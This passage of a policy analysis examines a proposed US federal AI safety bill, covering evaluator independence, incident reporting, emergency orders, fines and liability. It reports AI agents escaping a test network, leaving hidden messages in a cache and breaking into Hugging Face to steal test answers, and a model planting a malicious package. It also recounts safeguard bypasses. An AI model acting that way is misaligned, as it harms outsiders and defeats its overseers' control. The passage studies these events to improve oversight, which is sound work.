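Other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR's terms may be partly the result of hard bargaining.

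Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, is less independent. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Tom's Guide also reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which is different from the $1 billion contract that The American Conservative described. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

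OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

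In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of what Sam Altman pledged. The evaluators stay only for a short time, they can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make a similar complaint. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, says in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. However, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how missing evidence limits its conclusions.

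ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's controls work, but four studies of alignment and monitoring would probably cover only some of those controls.

Good outside reviewers can add judgments that readers would not get from a company's report alone. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, for example, METR judged the evidence on automated research differently than Anthropic did.

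Evaluators need enough time to use their access. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar objection to Anthropic's arrangement, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

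### Government examiners and the federal testing centre

Anthropic compares its evaluators from METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank inspectors have more power than METR, which can only publish what it finds. A bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, and the regulator can order the bank to make changes.

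Government examiners can fail too. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses in it but, according to the Fed's own review, didn't do enough to make the bank fix them. Examiners at an AI lab would need on-site access, clear powers, and superiors willing to use those powers.

The government already tests some models through the Commerce Department's CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes it easier to see what the models can do.

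CAISI can find flaws that a company has missed. In 2025 its staff discovered two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

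But CAISI has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, adds that CAISI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to the White House. One director lasted four days in April. White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

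A government tester can therefore be independent of the companies and still depend on politicians who favour them. The June draft of the federal bill would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress could also give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its results. Even then, testing before release would reveal little about the risks of stolen weights or dangerous internal use, so CAISI would work better checking the IVOs' results than replacing the IVOs.

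### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on company-paid auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors of their choice. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one.

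Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits. The plants responded by reducing their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

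The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than the adequacy of a safety framework. A compliance audit is fairly similar to the audits in Gujarat, because a second auditor can check whether Larkspur ran a promised test. But an IVO that puts Larkspur's risk at one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 may be lenient without lying, and no engineer can go back and measure the true figure. An IVO may be just as tempted to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat were, and the changes tested there may do less to prevent it.

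The FRONTIER Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company or charging fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign auditors and IVOs and pay them from fees collected from all developers. The bill already allows something like the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary may order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Using that power regularly on randomly chosen reports would make leniency riskier.

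### Whether there would be enough good verifiers

The bill resembles a system that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill would create a market that attracts former lab engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government AI institutes. He expects companies to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. He is probably right, but companies may also avoid strict ones, and an IVO can work faster and charge less by checking less carefully.

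The market for IVOs would be tiny. If three IVOs shared six very large developers, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost it about half its income from assessments. The people best qualified to work for an IVO have often worked for the labs or hope to. A small non-profit might also struggle to afford secure offices and experts in every field. The bill lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work, so an organisation like SecureBio could assess biological risks without needing a licence.

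The bill guards against capture mainly by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if, for instance, the IVO loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or it approves models whose protections prove inadequate. In the last case, an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the government may hesitate to revoke the licence of one of only three IVOs. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, four large firms were left to audit most big American companies, and losing another would have been very disruptive.

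The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, insurers might refuse to cover IVOs, since a single pandemic would bankrupt the insurer. But the bill goes too far, because a grossly negligent IVO would pay nothing. Capped liability for gross negligence would give it some reason to avoid bad assessments.

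Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. But its rules on audits and assessments don't require companies to log their models' actions as they happen, so an IVO might arrive after an incident and find no record of it. The tamper-proof records in OpenAI's own guidelines would be a good minimum requirement.

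The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and how independent they are. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, when there may be hardly any IVOs to describe. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence took another six months, a very large developer would have until about the end of June 2029 to hire an IVO, and the IVO's first report might not arrive until the end of that year. The wait could be longer, because the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. Congress could shorten it by allowing provisional licences for organisations that already assess the labs, and by giving developers 90 days instead of a year to hire an IVO.

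## Which incidents would be reported, and when could the government stop a model?

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, companies would have to report serious incidents from about late December 2027, perhaps two years before any licensed assessor reported. In the meantime, the government would learn of most dangers from the companies. If a danger was urgent, the government's main power would be an emergency order to stop the model.

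### What a company would have to report

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. There is a "loss of control" of the model, a phrase the bill does not define.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

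The federal bill drops California's condition that a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The 72 hours would start when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and Congress would get a yearly summary without company names.

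The bill does not require the company to tell the victim, so it would still have let OpenAI wait 29 days before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Congress could fix this by requiring the company to warn the victim by the same deadline.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with weakened refusals. The agents took test solutions, not OpenAI's weights, and nobody has reported harm on a catastrophic scale, so the first two parts of the definition don't apply.

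"Loss of control" probably covers this incident, because OpenAI had confined the models to a network without direct internet access and they left it without its knowledge. OpenAI could argue that it had told the models to attempt complex attacks and that they went too far in carrying out this task. But a developer that doesn't know its models are on the internet does not control them in any ordinary sense.

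The part about deception is harder to apply. The test measured hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion for evaluations might not cover it. Some of the activity may not have been an evaluation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI's later presentation described a training run. The exclusion doesn't mention training. It also applies only to deception, so OpenAI could not use it to avoid reporting a loss of control.

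The deadline depends on when OpenAI knew enough. Willison's timeline gives three possible dates:

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Agents had overloaded an internal software cache; OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the agents' messages and fixed the flaw | 7 July, if this was already a loss of control |
| 19 July | Someone had attacked the cache again, and the attack was linked to the hacking tests | 22 July |
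| 20 July | The breach of Hugging Face was part of the same incident | 23 July |

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, so it could easily have met either of the later deadlines. The first date matters more because the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so a report on 7 July would have given the government four days' warning. Because the bill leaves the phrase undefined, OpenAI could argue that on 4 July it had seen only a fault in its own systems.

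Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes the delay between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation to the victim. That delay would not by itself break the bill's deadline, because the reporting period starts when the company knows of the attack, not when the attack happens. A company can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but the reporting period may never start if nobody is monitoring the agents.

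### Anthropic's malicious package

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

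This case is less clear-cut. The package may have fooled the people who installed it, but the bill counts only deception by a model "against its frontier developer", so whether Anthropic had to report the incident would again depend on "loss of control". If the model did what the test asked and staff had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet, Anthropic could argue that the model had not escaped anyone's control. A regulator could reply that the model had run code on strangers' computers without permission. If the incident had to be reported, a report filed on 30 July would be on time only if Anthropic had learned the relevant facts on or after 27 July.

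The 15 systems were equally exposed whether the model or its testers were at fault. Congress could settle this by defining loss of control as any case in which a model acts on a computer system its developer had not authorised it to use. Both incidents would then count, and many smaller ones might too, including the 80 or more losses of control that California's Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted. The law could keep the 72-hour deadline for incidents that reach outsiders and let companies list the rest monthly.

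### Reports on internal use

As in California, large developers would also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They would send the summaries to the Under Secretary, who could agree to a different schedule.

OpenAI says the prototype in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A company doesn't have to publish a report on such a model, so the quarterly summary might be the only routine document from which the government could learn of its risks. But the summary contains only what the company has noticed. The agents had been using the software cache as a message board since May, and OpenAI deleted their messages on 4 July, so a June summary would probably not have mentioned them.

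The bill's ban on false statements covers only the public reports on new models. General federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, but a careless or very thin summary is not a lie. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring the summary to include specific information, such as the number of times agents got around a control.

### Two ways to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four stages:

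1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
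3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained, would require a judge's approval before the government could stop a model. According to Business Today, Commerce officials who determined that a model posed an imminent risk could not shut it down themselves and would have to ask the same Washington court to suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

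Getting a judge's approval before stopping a model takes time. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI's agents went from gaining access to Hugging Face's systems to controlling several of its server clusters in under 13 hours. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours, but officials would first have to collect the evidence and explain it to a judge who may never have dealt with such a case. If the judge wrongly refused, people could go on using a dangerous model.

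The FRONTIER Act is faster but easier to abuse. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. A company could lose 45 days of sales because of one official's preliminary opinion. The Secretary could also choose the officer who would hear the company's objections. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the damage, but the threat of losing 45 days of sales may still make a company do what the government wants.

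Either power could also be used too late. Anthropic's draft requires a danger that is both foreseeable and imminent, and a judge might not find one until an attack was under way. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the catastrophe itself need not be near. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses a catastrophic risk today, and an aggressive Secretary could use it to stop almost any powerful model for 45 days. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and a cautious Secretary might wait for proof that would satisfy that court.

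No order can recall weights that a developer has published. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. But anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. To stop a model whose weights will be published, the government therefore has to act before release, when it is hardest to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

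### How the government stopped two models in June

The Commerce Department has already forced a company to withdraw its newest models, without either of these laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

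The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress the order was based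 on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

The legal basis was export control. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this letter cited two authorities:

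- a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order applied to nearly all foreigners
- a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security

The main doubt is whether letting someone use a model over the internet exports anything. The user receives answers but not the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June.

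The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again, with no defined criteria and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

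### June under the two designs

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed a near-term risk of a catastrophe large enough to meet the draft's thresholds. If weaker models on sale could do the same thing, the department would probably have failed, and Fable 5 would have stayed available. That seems like the right result on the public evidence. But Anthropic had just lost two products and would want that result, so Congress should check whether the draft would still work against a real danger. For example, if Amazon had found a way to remove all the model's safeguards, a judge would have had to decide the case on a Friday night.

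Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order that same evening and lifted it 18 days later. That is well within the 45-day limit, so no court would have had to consider whether he was right. But he would have had to give his reasons, name the conditions for lifting the order and send a copy to Congress within three days. Anthropic would have known on the first day what to fix, whereas the government's letter in June gave no specific details of its concern.

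The bill also bars any federal official, including the President, from limiting a frontier model in any other way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause may not prevent another order like the one in June, because the government based that order on national security and foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk. It could cite the same grounds again and argue that the clause did not apply. If a court agreed, the government could issue the order without following the bill's safeguards.

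Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to any order that withdraws a model because of what the model can do, but not to ordinary export controls on particular countries and customers. It should also let affected customers sue. The bill gives only the developer an express right to challenge an unauthorised order, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

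Informal pressure is harder to prevent because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

A better design would combine the two. The Secretary could stop a model at once, so the government would lose no time in a real emergency, but the order would end after seven days unless a judge extended it. By 19 June, either Fable 5 would have returned or a judge would have heard the government's evidence.

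### Earlier and milder measures

Fathom wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools" for acting before a catastrophe is imminent, but does not list them. The FRONTIER Act already allows partial restrictions, such as limiting a model to certain users or purposes, but the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk before imposing any of them.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a lower trigger would help. On 4 July, OpenAI knew that agents had caused an outage, and it had revoked credentials and fixed a flaw. Few officials would have called that an imminent catastrophe, and an order to suspend the model would have been excessive. But the government could have ordered OpenAI to cut the test environment off from every other network until an outsider had checked it. That would have been a small burden on OpenAI and might well have prevented the attack a week later. By the time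 anyone could have justified an emergency order, the attack was over, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype itself.

Congress could match the measure to the evidence:

| What the government can show | What it could order |
|---|---|
| A company has not fixed a weakness that its assessor reported | A repair by a fixed date, with a fine for each day of delay |
| A model has got around a control, but has harmed nobody outside the company | An outside check before the test or training run continues |
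| A company's safeguards would probably fail against a serious attacker | Access only for vetted customers |
| A catastrophic risk is imminent | Suspension of the model |

The bill doesn't penalise a company that ignores its assessor, and the first measure would also correct this. Officials may use milder powers more often and with less thought, so each order should have an expiry date and a quick appeal, though the government wouldn't need a judge's approval before requiring a company to disconnect a test computer.

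### What the fines would cost

The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million per violation per day also covers a missed incident report. The fine for violating an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. For a single violation, the maximum daily fine would be about 0.6 per cent of that daily revenue for a missed report and 5.6 per cent for violating an emergency order.

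| Breach | Maximum fine per day | Share of $178 million | Fine for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to register | $10,000 | 0.006 per cent | $300,000 |
| Failing to report one incident | $1 million | 0.6 per cent | $30 million |
| Failing to report 80 incidents | $80 million | 45 per cent | $2.4 billion |
| Violating an emergency order | $10 million | 5.6 per cent | $300 million |

A company of this size that reported one incident 30 days late would be fined at most about four hours of revenue. If it hid 80 incidents and a court treated each as a separate violation, the fine would be nearly half the revenue it earned while hiding them. The way a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the fine Congress sets for each one.

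The bill is unclear about how to count violations of an emergency order. Suppose a model brings in a third of the company's revenue, or about $59 million a day. If each day the company defies the order is one violation, it pays $10 million a day and keeps $49 million, less its running costs. If a court counted release, internal use and further training as three violations, the company would pay $30 million a day and might still profit. Larkspur's revenue is $900 million a year, or only about $2.5 million a day, so a single $10 million fine would be four times its daily revenue.

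Prison is probably a stronger deterrent than fines for the largest companies, because executives can't pass a prison term on to shareholders. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs others to, could spend up to ten years in prison. A court could also order the company to comply. Neither the prison term nor the larger fine applies to a missed incident report. A fine based on revenue would work better there. At the European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, a company with $65 billion in yearly turnover could pay $1.95 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could pay $365 million for leaving one incident unreported for a year.

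### Whistleblowers

Fines deter a company only if it expects to be caught. Employees are often the first to know about an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report one confidentially to the Under Secretary. But it doesn't prohibit companies from firing employees who do. Anthropic's draft would require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, according to Business Today and Baker Botts. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed such protections in a separate bill in May 2025.

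California's SB 53 already protects some staff at frontier developers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave this protection in place, because the bill displaces state law on only three subjects, and employment is not one of them. But the protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software cache and finds agents leaving each other messages in it might not qualify.

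A federal law should therefore protect anyone who works for the company, including contractors and embedded evaluators. It should also protect people whose reports turn out to be honest mistakes. An employee who sees a strange log file can't know whether a court would call it a loss of control. If the law protects only those who turn out to be right, most people will wait until they are certain.

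### Liability

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on when a developer must compensate victims. Its only liability clause protects the licensed assessors. Victims would have to rely on existing law, most of it state law on negligence and defective products, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

Existing law is hard to apply to break-ins by AI agents. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have intended or known of the unauthorised access, and apparently no one at OpenAI did. Hugging Face could instead argue that OpenAI was negligent in containing its agents, but many state courts limit negligence claims for purely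 financial losses.

The published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no new right for victims to sue. Two other proposals deal with liability more directly. One is the Senate framework that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. The other is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, whose liability clause covers only military and intelligence contractors that conceal a serious risk.

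The FRONTIER Act could still make negligence cases easier to win. If an assessor told Larkspur that its filters were too weak, and Larkspur did nothing, a victim could use the published summary as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Larkspur would then have a financial reason to strengthen the filters. Because a lawsuit can't recover more than the company is worth, Congress could also require large developers to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, as it does for nuclear operators. Insurers would then have a reason to check the filters before a disaster.
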